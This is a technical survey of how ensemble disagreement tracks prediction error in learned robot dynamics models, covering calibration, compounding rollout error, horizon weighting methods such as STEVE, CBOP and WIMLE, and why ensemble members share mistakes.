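As with any rare event, most alarms can be false even when a threshold catches most errors. Suppose the hospital robot's model badly mispredicts 1% of steps, and a threshold catches 90% of these but falsely flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 steps, it flags 90 of the 100 bad steps and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 15% of the 585 alarms are real. At ten steps per second, the robot gets about 35 alarms a minute, of which about 5 are real. To make half the alarms real without missing more errors, an engineer would have to cut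 the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be real depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A method that trains on imagined data can tolerate many false alarms, because discarding a good imagined transition wastes only a little computation, but a delivery robot that brakes 30 times a minute for no reason is useless. The share of alarms that are real also changes with the route. If the robot enters a part of the hospital where 10% of steps are bad, and the threshold still catches the same fraction of bad steps and falsely flags the same fraction of good ones, two in three alarms will be real.

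### Following the error rather than the distance

The values in the right-hand columns of the table are lower throughout, although the gap narrows for the most extreme 1%. The scores therefore follow the model's error more closely than they follow distance from the data, and they can be low even far from the data.

Over 30,000 imagined trajectories, the median error and the median distance from the recorded data both mostly rose with the number of steps, but the two did not always rise together within a single trajectory. Errors came in spikes, after which the rollout often returned to accurate predictions. On one hopper trajectory, Lu and colleagues point out a spike at states close to the recorded data and accurate predictions at states unlike the recorded data. Large distances tended to follow spikes in error, presumably because a bad prediction takes the rollout to unfamiliar states,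 where the model may then predict well again.

Low disagreement far from the training data can be correct or misleading. If the model has learned a law that holds there, low disagreement is correct, and a policy can safely use imagined experience outside the recorded data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why model-based methods work as well as they do. They also mention feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. The ensemble members may then represent an unfamiliar state much like a familiar one and agree on a wrong prediction.

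Since the scores detected large errors well in these tests, the harmless kind of confidence was probably more common. But this result is averaged over two robots, so it does not help an engineer judge a particular confident prediction. An engineer who needs the robot to stay near its training data would do better to measure that distance directly.

### Correcting the scale on held-out data

A score with a good ranking but a bad scale seems easy to fix by measuring how far off the model's predicted uncertainty is on transitions it did not train on, then correcting for the difference. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) did this for dynamics models in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon had published a year earlier.

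They call a model calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. For one continuous variable, let $F_i$ be the predicted cumulative distribution for held-out transition $i$, so that $F_i(y)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than $y$. The model is calibrated if outcomes fall below the predicted 10% point 10% of the time, and likewise for every other level $p$. To see how far it is from this, one counts

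$$R(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[F_i(s'_i)\le p\big],$$

the fraction of the $N$ held-out outcomes that fell below the predicted $p$ point. The corrected distribution is $R(F(y))$. In practice, one fits a smooth increasing curve to these fractions.

Suppose the robot's model predicts stopping distances with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but its errors on the held-out stops have a standard deviation of 4 cm. According to the model, 95% of stops should be at most 3.3 cm longer than predicted. Only 79% are, so $R(0.95)=0.79$. The curve reaches 0.95 at the model's 99.95% point, so the corrected 95% bound is 6.6 cm above the prediction.

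For Gaussian predictions, this correction multiplies every interval of a given level by the same factor, here 2, so it cannot change how the predictions rank by interval width. Calibration alone is also a weak standard. Malik and colleagues note that a model that gives the same average prediction everywhere can be calibrated but is useless for choosing actions. A good model must also be sharp, meaning its distributions are as narrow as calibration allows.

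Their method repeats the correction as the agent learns. After each round of acting, it adds the new transitions to the dataset, holds some out, retrains the model on the rest, and refits the curve on the held-out transitions. They applied it to a variant of PETS, correcting each state variable separately. On half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best achievable return after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On two other simulated tasks, it did at least as well as the uncorrected version.

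The correction also changed decisions in a test on supermarket sales, in which an agent ordered perishable goods and was penalized for both waste and empty shelves. The uncorrected model led the agent to order too little. With the corrected model, waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of the goods, but unmet demand fell from 5.4% to 2.8%, and the total cost fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units.

These results show that better calibration can improve decisions, but they don't show that the intervals were right for the plans the agent considered. The definition of calibration assumes that new transitions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is twice the predicted value on ordinary stops and eight times the predicted value on fast corners. If the held-out data contain only ordinary stops, recalibration will double the predicted standard deviation,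 which will still be four times too small on fast corners. There, an interval meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time will contain it about 20% of the time.

Refitting after every round helps, because the held-out data then include states recent policies visited. But the dataset also keeps all the data from earlier policies, and it contains only actions the agent took, not the many others its planner compares.

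Theorists often assume much more than calibration on average. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) requires that, with high probability, the error stay within a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation at all states and actions at once. It adds that one-step predictions of neural networks can be recalibrated. However, recalibration on held-out data does not by itself guarantee this bound. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) called a provably well-calibrated dynamics model an open question, especially when the data shift, and used an ensemble as a heuristic substitute.

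Calibration does not require an ensemble. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* reports that a single well-calibrated model performs better than ensembles on D4RL. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that even an uncalibrated model may work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

### Easy trips and hard trips

The way an experimenter collects data can also make a correlation look better than it is. Suppose half of the hospital robot's trips are easy and half are hard. Error and disagreement are unrelated within any single trip, but both are higher on hard trips, by four times their within-trip standard deviation. If the experimenter pools the steps from all trips, the correlation is 0.8, even though disagreement contains no information about which moments of a trip are dangerous.

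To check for this, one subtracts each trip's average from its errors and from its disagreement scores, and correlates what remains. If both quantities also tend to rise over time, one has to remove the average at each time step as well. For the value $x_{it}$ at step $t$ of trip $i$, this gives

$$\tilde x_{it}=x_{it}-\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x_{\cdot t}+\bar x ,$$

where the three averages are over the trip, over all trips at that step, and over everything. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole trips, because neighbouring steps are far from independent.

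Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how closely disagreement followed error in a published ensemble for a four-legged robot, using 20 rollouts of 368 steps. The linear correlation was 0.61 with all steps pooled and 0.88 between rollout averages. Within rollouts it was 0.47, and it fell to 0.42 after also removing the average at each time step. Disagreement therefore helped identify which steps had high error, but it was better at telling bad rollouts from good ones. In rollouts of 8 or 32 steps, the correlation left after removing both averages was not clearly different from zero.

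These errors had accumulated over each rollout, so the figures do not test one-step error. For one-step predictions, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.83 between disagreement and error, though the error was larger than the spread implied in every ensemble tested. The correlation uses only one point from each of the 20 rollouts, so it cannot show whether disagreement identifies the steps within a rollout where the error is large. The ensemble may also have been trained on the same recordings.

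Lu and colleagues averaged their correlations over datasets, so differences between datasets don't inflate them, but differences between rollouts within a dataset still may. The same applies to the results of Qiao and colleagues. This matters less for a method that discards whole imagined rollouts, because it can use any signal that identifies the bad ones. It matters more for a robot deciding when to brake, which needs a signal that tracks error within a single trip.

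### How far the ranking carries

The comparison by Lu and colleagues is still a standard reference. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) cites it for the link between a model's errors and its epistemic uncertainty, and describes the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as the measure that existing methods use. Later tests by Qiao and colleagues and by Singh, who used a different architecture and robot, support Lu and colleagues' central result.

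The positive evidence is strongest for simulated robots whose state is a short, fully observed list of numbers, and for states near the training data. Half-cheetah and hopper have no hidden variables, such as the wetness of a floor, and no random variation that could be mistaken for uncertainty due to limited data. Even for these robots, disagreement can rank errors less accurately in states farther from the training data, as half-cheetah's imagined steps show. In a model that predicts compressed image features, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.68 when actions came from the policy for the task, but 0.03 when they were random.

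## Does disagreement keep up as errors compound over a rollout?

The comparison by Lu and colleagues covers only single-step error. A planner that simulates the hospital robot's next three seconds has to estimate how far the final predicted position will be from the real one.

### How one-step errors add up

Write $f$ for the true dynamics and $\hat f$ for the model, both deterministic to keep things simple. The real robot and the model start from the same state and follow the same actions, and after $h$ steps they are at $s_h$ and $\hat s_h$. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_h)$ splits the next error in two:

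$$e_{h+1}=\lVert\hat f(\hat s_h)-f(s_h)\rVert\le\underbrace{\lVert\hat f(\hat s_h)-f(\hat s_h)\rVert}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_h)-f(s_h)\rVert}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}.$$

Suppose the new error is never larger than $e$. Suppose also that the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that they take two states a distance $d$ apart to next states at most $Ld$ apart. Then $e_{h+1}\le e+Le_h$, which adds up over $h$ steps to

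$$e_h\le e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

This bound uses the model's error at the imagined states, where an agent computes disagreement during a rollout. An earlier version used the model's Lipschitz constant and its error at the real states.

When every member predicts from the same $\hat s_h$, even a perfect one-step signal would match only the error added at that step, because the calculation doesn't include the distance between $\hat s_h$ and the real state. Suppose the robot's model gets one turn wrong by 3 degrees and then predicts every later movement correctly. After another 10 m of corridor, the predicted position is about half a metre off. Disagreement might be high at the turn, but it would be low along the corridor while the error keeps growing.

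Which error matters depends on how the model is used. A method that trains a policy on imagined transitions needs the step from $\hat s_h$ to $\hat s_{h+1}$ to be realistic, which is possible even if the real robot would never have reached $\hat s_h$. A planner that has to steer the robot through a doorway needs an estimate of the error accumulated over the rollout.

One could estimate the accumulated error by multiplying the one-step disagreement at each step $i$ by $L^{h-i}$ and summing, but $L$ is unknown and differs greatly between an open corridor and the docking latch. The sum also ignores cancellation. With $L=1$ and an error of 1 cm per step, the total after 100 steps is 1 m if all the errors point the same way, but only about 10 cm if their signs are random. A model that underestimates the robot's acceleration will tend to do so at every step, so its errors will mostly not cancel.

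### Running the ensemble forward

The other option is to let the ensemble's own predictions drift apart. How far they drift depends on which state each member receives at the next step. Each trajectory can stay with one member throughout or switch to a randomly chosen member at every step, as in the two versions of PETS. A third scheme averages the members' predictions after each step and uses that average as the next input for every member.

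A system whose state is a single number, $x$, can show the difference. The state starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by $a$. The true $a$ is 1.05, but three ensemble members have learned 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03. After one step, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.016 and their mean is off by 0.04, so the error is 2.4 times the spread. After ten steps, the true state is 1.63, and the schemes give the following results.

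| Input at each step | Mean prediction | Error | Spread | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same member's last prediction | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| The last prediction of a randomly chosen member | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.057 | 9.3 |
| The ensemble mean | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.018 | 29 |

The error is almost the same in all three rows, but the spread differs by a factor of ten. With separate rollouts, the members end up at 0.90, 1.10 and 1.34, because each has applied its own wrong value ten times. If the members all receive the mean, they start the tenth step from 1.09, and the spread comes from that step alone.

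Switching members at random at each step gives an intermediate spread. A trajectory that draws the low member at one step will often draw the high one at another, so the deviations partly cancel and the spread grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. That growth rate would be right if a model's errors were independent from one step to the next, but here each member is wrong by the same factor at every step.

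Suppose an engineer stops the rollout when the spread exceeds 0.02. With separate rollouts, this happens at step 2. With the mean as the common input, it happens at step 22, when the error has reached 1.7.

In this example, separate rollouts keep the spread about as wrong as it was after one step, instead of letting it fall further behind the error. They don't remove the initial shortfall, because all three members underestimate $a$ and the true state is therefore outside their range at every step.

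Feeding back the mean produces one trajectory, so a policy has to choose only one action at each step and a recurrent network has to keep only one internal state. With separate rollouts, a policy will choose different actions in each copy, so some of the spread will come from the actions. But the mean can be a state that no member predicts. If half of the members predict that the robot will pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the mean trajectory goes through the pillar.

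### A hundred imagined steps on a walking robot

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) relied on disagreement over much longer rollouts than most earlier methods. Its model, RWM-U, is a recurrent network that reads the last 32 observations from a robot and passes a summary to five small output networks, or heads. Each head predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The average of the five means becomes the next input, and the variance across the five means is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Li, Krause and Hutter trained policies on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, and penalized disagreement.

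Li and colleagues compared the model's predictions with recordings from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They plotted error and disagreement over time and reported that disagreement "closely follows the trend" of the error, though two curves can rise together whatever the ratio between them. They also describe the uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons". The policies ran on the real ANYmal D and on a humanoid, which is strong evidence that the whole method works but much weaker evidence that disagreement keeps up with accumulated error, because a penalty can help a policy without matching that error.

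Singh measured that ratio in a preprint, using the released RWM-U ensemble and the ten 20-second recordings that came with it. The recordings yield 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps each. Singh also rebuilt the model, checked that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the original code, and trained new ensembles.

Disagreement ranked the errors well over the first 100 predicted steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Errors grow with depth, so counting the steps also ranks them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better from step 8 onwards. Over 100 steps, disagreement's linear correlation with the error was also 0.28 higher than that of the size of the model's predicted movement, another signal that needs no ensemble. Over whole trajectories, Singh's planned test of that second comparison was inconclusive. Like Singh's other pooled correlations, the 0.90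 partly reflects the difference between easy and hard trajectories.

The spread was far too small. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were smaller than the spread, instead of the expected 68%. When Singh rolled out each head on its own predictions instead of the mean, coverage rose to 33%. This closed three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce an error-to-spread ratio of 30 to about 2.3. Most of the shortfall in this model therefore comes from how the ensemble is rolled out, much as in the example with three members.

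The spread was already too small at the first predicted step, where the input is a real observation, so the rest of the shortfall does not come from propagation. Coverage at that step was 16%, and the spread had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%. The table compares the released ensemble with two that Singh trained. The second column is the mean squared error at the first step divided by the value the spread implies, so a correct spread would give 1.

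| Ensemble | Squared error relative to spread, first step | Coverage over 100 steps, separate rollouts | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, five heads | 174 | 33% | 20 |
| Rebuilt, five heads | 7.6 | 46% | 4 |
| Five separately trained networks | 2.6 | 60% | 4 |

Separately trained networks came closest. The members of a multi-head ensemble share a recurrent trunk and 89% of their parameters, so an error in the trunk affects all of them. But the separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and when the sizes were matched, the improvement was too small to confirm with Singh's test. The 60% figure also comes from only four trajectories. In a larger test with 20 trajectories, ensembles of three separate networks reached 48% and ensembles of five heads reached 42%.

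### A variance that training pushes to zero

The heads' predicted variances turned out to be useless, for an unrelated reason. The released code does not minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. It draws a sample $\hat y=\mu+\sigma\xi$ from the predicted distribution, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, and minimises the squared distance between that sample and the true outcome $y$. On average, that loss is

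$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

Any noise the network adds to its prediction makes the loss larger, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the environment is. The negative log-likelihood prevents this by dividing the squared error by $\sigma^2$. In the released model, $\sigma$ at the first step was more than 1,800 times smaller than the error.

Singh confirmed the cause on artificial data with known noise. With the sampled loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and did not follow the true level. With the likelihood loss, which the code includes but does not use, the predicted noise was correct to within 2% on average. Li and colleagues had written that the learned variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively". The error did not directly affect their policies, because the penalty uses only the disagreement between the means. A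 planner that relied on the predicted noise would have used badly wrong estimates, and other projects could make the same mistake. Singh found one other public codebase, out of 13, with an option to train this kind of variance output on sampled squared error.

### Rescaling the spread for each horizon

The factor by which Singh had to multiply the released ensemble's spread to bring coverage to 68% rose with rollout length, from 6.6 at the first step to 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A constant factor would be easy to correct or absorb into the penalty weight, but a correction fitted to single steps would leave the spread more than four times too small over 100 steps.

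Singh fitted a separate scaling factor for the spread at each horizon on nine of the ten recordings and tested it on the tenth, holding out each recording in turn. Coverage at one standard deviation then came within ten percentage points of the expected 68% at all six horizons tested. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was only 84% instead of 95%. The errors have heavy tails, with very large errors more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same share of small ones. Rescaling the spread cannot change that shape, and these rare large errors matter most for a robot near a staircase.

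The correction also worked less reliably on new data. On recordings that Singh's own ensembles had never seen, pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks were close enough to the target to pass. Fitting a correction factor to held-out data resembles conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage only if the new episodes are exchangeable with those used for fitting.

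All these numbers come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a tiny fraction of the data that Li and colleagues used for training. The same recordings may also have been in the released ensemble's training data. RWM-U's first author told Singh that the released code is several revisions away from the setup that produced the ensemble.

The low coverage Singh found applies to the version in Li and colleagues' equations, where every ensemble member takes the mean as input. Singh didn't test the scheme the released code uses to generate imagined experience for training, which carries one ensemble member forward in each simulated copy of the robot. Singh also trained no policies, so we don't know whether a better scale would have made the robots walk better.

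The finding that disagreement didn't accumulate is a reason not to treat a band of disagreement around a predicted path as the range of places where the robot may end up. As Singh points out, it doesn't count against using disagreement as a penalty on single transitions. The shortfall at the first step is more relevant to that use.

### Stopping a rollout early

If the ensemble's spread can't measure accumulated error but ranks steps fairly well, it could sensibly be used to decide how long a rollout should be. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a method from Janner and colleagues, uses no warning signal and limits accumulated error by keeping rollouts short. On several tasks, it lengthens them on a fixed linear schedule as training goes on.

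A schedule makes every rollout equally long at a given stage of training. For the hospital robot, it would allow as many steps around a fast corner as along a familiar corridor. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead use a threshold that makes the length depend on where the rollout goes, so it can continue for a long time in the corridor but stops almost immediately at the corner.

Stopping a rollout when one-step disagreement is high still leaves accumulated error unmeasured. In the example of the 3-degree turn, a threshold would work if disagreement at the turn exceeded it. If disagreement were just below the threshold, the rollout would continue down the corridor and nothing later would stop it. Latent rollouts in image-based world models can pose a similar problem when they are drawn back to familiar regions, where disagreement is low. Infoprop, a 2025 method by Frauenknecht and colleagues,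 instead decides when to stop using an information-theoretic measure of how corrupted the imagined data are.

Rollout length also matters when training the model. A model trained only on single steps always receives real states as input, so it is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors. The alternative is to feed its predictions back during training and penalise the error over several steps. In Singh's comparison, the single-step model had 5.9 times the error of the multi-step model over 368 steps, and it was worse on all ten recordings. It seemed slightly better at the first step, though not consistently across recordings.

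But long training rollouts take a lot of compute, and early in training they consist mostly of accumulated error. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) therefore cut training rollouts short when disagreement became too high, in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*. They first trained a model like RWM-U for 60 iterations without truncation, and set the threshold to the median disagreement at the second predicted step near the end of this warm-up. After that, each batch of rollouts ran for 4 to 32 steps, stopping within that range once its average disagreement reached the threshold. The rollouts grew longer as the heads' disagreement fell, without a schedule.

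The table shows their results on simulated ANYmal D data, averaged over three training runs. The errors are root-mean-square errors on normalised states, and the last column is the total number of rollout steps in training.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after the warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
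| Cut by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Compared with fixed rollouts of 32 steps, cutting rollouts off based on disagreement used 72% fewer steps and gave lower errors over both 32 and 160 steps. But fixed rollouts of 8 steps saved nearly as many steps and were more accurate over 32 steps. The adaptive method was better over 160 steps, probably because its later training rollouts were longer. A simple schedule that lengthens the rollouts over time might do as well, but Zymla and colleagues didn't test one. Their results show that starting with short rollouts and ending with long ones works well, but not that disagreement is needed to set the lengths.

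### Weighting predictions by their spread

Cutting a rollout treats every step as either usable or useless. STEVE (stochastic ensemble value expansion), a 2018 method, keeps all the horizons, or rollout lengths, and gives the uncertain ones less weight. The agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It can compute a training target for $Q$ by simulating $i$ steps with the model, adding up the predicted rewards, and using $Q$ to estimate the reward after that. As $i$ increases, the target depends more on the model and less on $Q$.

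Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, trained ensembles of dynamics models, reward models and $Q$ functions. Each dynamics model runs forward on its own predictions. At every horizon, all the combinations of ensemble members together give a set of targets with mean $\bar T_i$ and variance $v_i$. The final target weights the horizons by the inverse of their variance:

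$$T=\sum_i w_i\bar T_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j}.$$

If the means at three horizons are 10, 12 and 20 and their variances are 4, 1 and 16, the target is 12.0. A plain average would be 14, but the third estimate gets little weight because its variance is high.

In STEVE, each ensemble member follows its own trajectory, so the spread between members accumulates over the rollout. STEVE measures this spread in predicted reward rather than in metres or radians, so a difference between members counts only if it affects the task.

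On a small test problem with a perfect model, both STEVE and an earlier fixed-horizon method needed a fifth as much data as a model-free agent. With a noisy model, the fixed-horizon method diverged, but STEVE still learned with half as much data as the model-free agent. On simulated robots, with four runs per task, STEVE was the only method tested that made significant progress on the four hardest tasks within 5 million frames.

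The squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, but STEVE leaves out the bias because Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate it. In the three-member example, the average squared error of a member's separate rollout at step 10 is 0.29, and variance makes up only 11% of that. If all the models overestimate the reward of a plan by a similar amount, STEVE will give that estimate a high weight.

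Unlike an agent that keeps collecting data, one that learns from a fixed dataset can't discover such an overestimate by trying the plan. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, found that the weighted mean alone failed in this setting because the value estimates became too high. Their method, CBOP, uses the same weights but also computes a variance for the combined estimate, $1/\sum_j(1/v_j)$, and subtracts a multiple of its square root from the target. In the numerical example, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.87, so subtracting twice that lowers the target from 12.0 to 10.3.

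On the D4RL tasks, CBOP scored 116% higher than MOPO and matched or beat the best previous methods on all 18 datasets. But its formula treats the horizons as independent. The estimates for five and six steps share five steps of the same rollout, so they will often be wrong together, and the combined standard deviation is then too small. Using a larger multiple of it can compensate, but that multiple has to be tuned. Like STEVE, CBOP uses disagreement mainly to decide which horizon to favour.

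### Weighting single transitions

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) weights individual imagined transitions. Its models take the state, the action and a random input. For each recorded transition, a model makes predictions from several random inputs, and training improves only the prediction closest to the real outcome. This lets the model learn two separate outcomes, such as the docking latch catching or missing.

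At each imagined step, WIMLE computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predictions over all models and several random inputs, so it includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The transition then enters the training of the policy's value estimates with the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\sigma}.$$

Real transitions have a weight of 1, and rollouts are up to 8 steps long. Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated control tasks. On a set of 14 humanoid tasks, it solved 8, while the two strongest competitors solved 4 and 5. On a difficult running task, it was more than 50% more data-efficient than the best competitor. These comparisons cover the whole method, including the new kind of model, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

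The weights differ only mildly. A transition with $\sigma=0.1$ has a weight of 0.91 and one with $\sigma=1$ has 0.5, whereas inverse-variance weights would differ by a factor of 100. Aghabozorgi and colleagues justify their choice with a classical theorem about averaging noisy measurements, but the theorem assumes that the measurements are unbiased. An imagined transition with too much tyre grip gives a biased target, and a lower weight only reduces that target's influence.

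They also expect later steps to get lower weights because uncertainty grows as errors accumulate. But at each step, all the models predict from the same imagined state, so $\sigma$ doesn't include error carried forward from earlier steps. It will rise with depth only if the rollout reaches states where the models disagree more or the outcome is more random. Weighting by $\sigma$ is a reasonable way to decide which transitions to learn from, since a step can be realistic wherever it starts, but it would not show whether the imagined robot is still anywhere near where the real one would be.

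## Why do ensemble members make the same mistake?

Singh found that even at the first predicted step, the errors of five separately trained networks were larger than their spread implied, so part of the shortfall doesn't come from rollouts. Ensemble members can make the same mistake, and some short algebra shows which part of the error their disagreement misses.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Let $M$ members predict $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average prediction. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the error of the average:

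$$\mu_m-y=(\mu_m-\bar\mu)+(\bar\mu-y).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar\mu-y)$ times the average of $\mu_m-\bar\mu$, which is zero. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar\mu-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble's error}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2}_{\text{members' average error}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity and called the last term the ensemble's ambiguity. The identity holds exactly for every input, however the members are trained. They pointed out that the ambiguity does not depend on the true value $y$, so one can compute it without knowing $y$.

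Suppose the hospital robot switches off its motors at the top of a short ramp. Three members predict that it will roll 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 m, but it rolls 3.0 m. Their squared errors are 1.00, 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.007. The variance of the predictions accounts for 0.007 of that average, and the squared error of the mean prediction accounts for the other 1.0. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.08 m, while the mean prediction is off by 1.0 m, about twelve times as much. If the robot had rolled 2.0 m, the standard deviation would still have been 0.08 m, but the mean prediction would have had no error.

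The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. High disagreement therefore proves that at least some members are wrong, but not that the ensemble is. For example, if the members predict 1, 3 and 5 m and the truth is 3 m, their mean is exactly right. Low disagreement doesn't show whether the members or the ensemble are accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby also explained that low disagreement is most misleading in a strongly biased ensemble, whose networks compute very similar functions and therefore agree even outside the training set.

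To see how much of the error is shared, treat the training data and the training method as fixed, so that only the random seeds differ. At a given state, let $b$ be the error of the average prediction over all possible seeds, and let $v$ be the variance between seeds. For independently trained members,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar\mu-y)^2\big]=b^2+\frac vM,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)v.$$

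The shared bias $b$ counts fully towards the error and not at all towards the disagreement.

### Where shared errors come from

Ensemble members make the same mistake when its cause is present in every training run. In a standard ensemble, most causes are common to all the runs, because the runs differ only in their initial weights, the order of the data and sometimes the bootstrap sample.

The members all lack the same data. If the robot has never carried more than 20 kg, no member has been trained on examples of it braking with 60 kg. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling light trips never produces a heavy one. The members' predictions may still differ, depending on how they extrapolate.

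Members with the same architecture tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and far enough from the data it continues in a straight line. But braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that decelerates at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s and 2.0 m from 2 m/s. If the recordings end at 1 m/s, extending the curve in a straight line from there gives 1.5 m at 2 m/s. The members' slopes will differ a little, but most will predict a distance about half a metre too short.

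Shared layers restrict the members further. When five output heads use one trunk, they can differ only in what they do with the trunk's features. Suppose the floor was level in almost all recordings, so the trunk learned to discard the robot's tilt. On a ramp, each head then receives the features of a level floor, and the heads agree on a prediction that would be right there. Singh's comparison with separate networks, described earlier, suggests that this effect can be large.

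A shared loss leads the members to the same wrong prediction. Squared error is lowest at the average outcome, so at the docking latch every member predicts a speed between the two real ones. In a more extreme case, the loss in the code Singh examined pushed the variance outputs of all five heads towards zero.

Ensemble members can all learn the same false rule when the state leaves out a variable that affects the dynamics. Suppose a robot's motors weaken as its battery drains, but the state doesn't include the battery's charge. In the training data, the battery is usually low when the robot drives down the corridor to its charger, so every member learns that the motors are weak in that corridor. When the robot drives through it with a full battery, they all underestimate its acceleration.

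The true dynamics may also be too complicated for any member to represent. As a wheel turns further into a corner, its sideways grip rises, levels off and then falls, and a linear model can't follow this curve. Recording more corners won't fix this, because the linear members will all converge on the same best-fitting line and be wrong at the same wheel angles.

Detection depends partly on whether an error already appears on the recorded data. Errors from compromising between two outcomes or from using too simple a model do appear there, so training can measure their size. An unobserved variable usually causes some visible error too, but only a little in the battery example, because the recordings contain few exceptions to the false rule. Errors from missing data and bad extrapolation don't appear until the robot goes somewhere new.

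### An experiment with models that are too small

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, studied models that are too simple for their task, a problem they call model inadequacy. They distinguish it from parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about which parameter values produced the data. Ensembles estimate parameter uncertainty. More data reduces that uncertainty but not model inadequacy.

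Their simplest test used the function

$$y=x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x),$$

with no noise and 5,000 training points between −1 and 2. They trained a large network with three hidden layers of 64 units, a medium one with a single layer of 2,048 units and a small one with a single layer of 64. For each size, they compared a learned variance with four methods for parameter uncertainty: an ensemble of ten networks, two kinds of ensemble with randomised priors (explained below), and dropout, which measures how much one network's prediction varies when some of its units are switched off at random.

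The large networks fitted the function well, and the ensemble's variance was low on the training interval and high outside it, as it should be. The small and medium networks couldn't fit the function everywhere. On the training interval, all four methods for estimating parameter uncertainty failed to show where the predictions were wrong, while the learned variance tracked the errors reliably.

With 5,000 points on a short interval, the data nearly determine which curve a small network learns, so the ensemble members all learn nearly the same wrong curve. Training fits the learned variance, by contrast, to the error that remains. Abbas and colleagues write that one can view a complex function as a simple one with complex disturbances. A model that can only fit a straight line to $x+\sin x$ will treat the sine wave as noise, and its learned variance will be high where the wave takes the function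 far from the line. Counting model inadequacy as noise is a flaw when the aim is to separate ignorance from chance, but it is useful for detecting errors.

They then tested whether this matters for planning, on the simulated two-link pendulum Acrobot. The agent improved its value estimates with short rollouts through a learned model, similar to STEVE but without an ensemble. The model had one hidden layer of 128, 64, 16 or 4 units. The rollouts could help the agent learn faster than DQN, a standard method that uses no dynamics model, when the model had 128 or 64 units, but could ruin learning when it had 16 or 4.

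To prevent this, Abbas and colleagues gave uncertain rollouts less weight. If $\sigma^2_{1:h}$ is the sum of the predicted variances over the first $h$ steps, the target based on $h$ steps got the weight

$$w_h=\frac{\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

With the learned variance in this formula, the agent learned faster than DQN and reached the same final performance, even with the model that had 4 hidden units. Training the model with the variance loss but weighting all its rollouts equally did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the weights.

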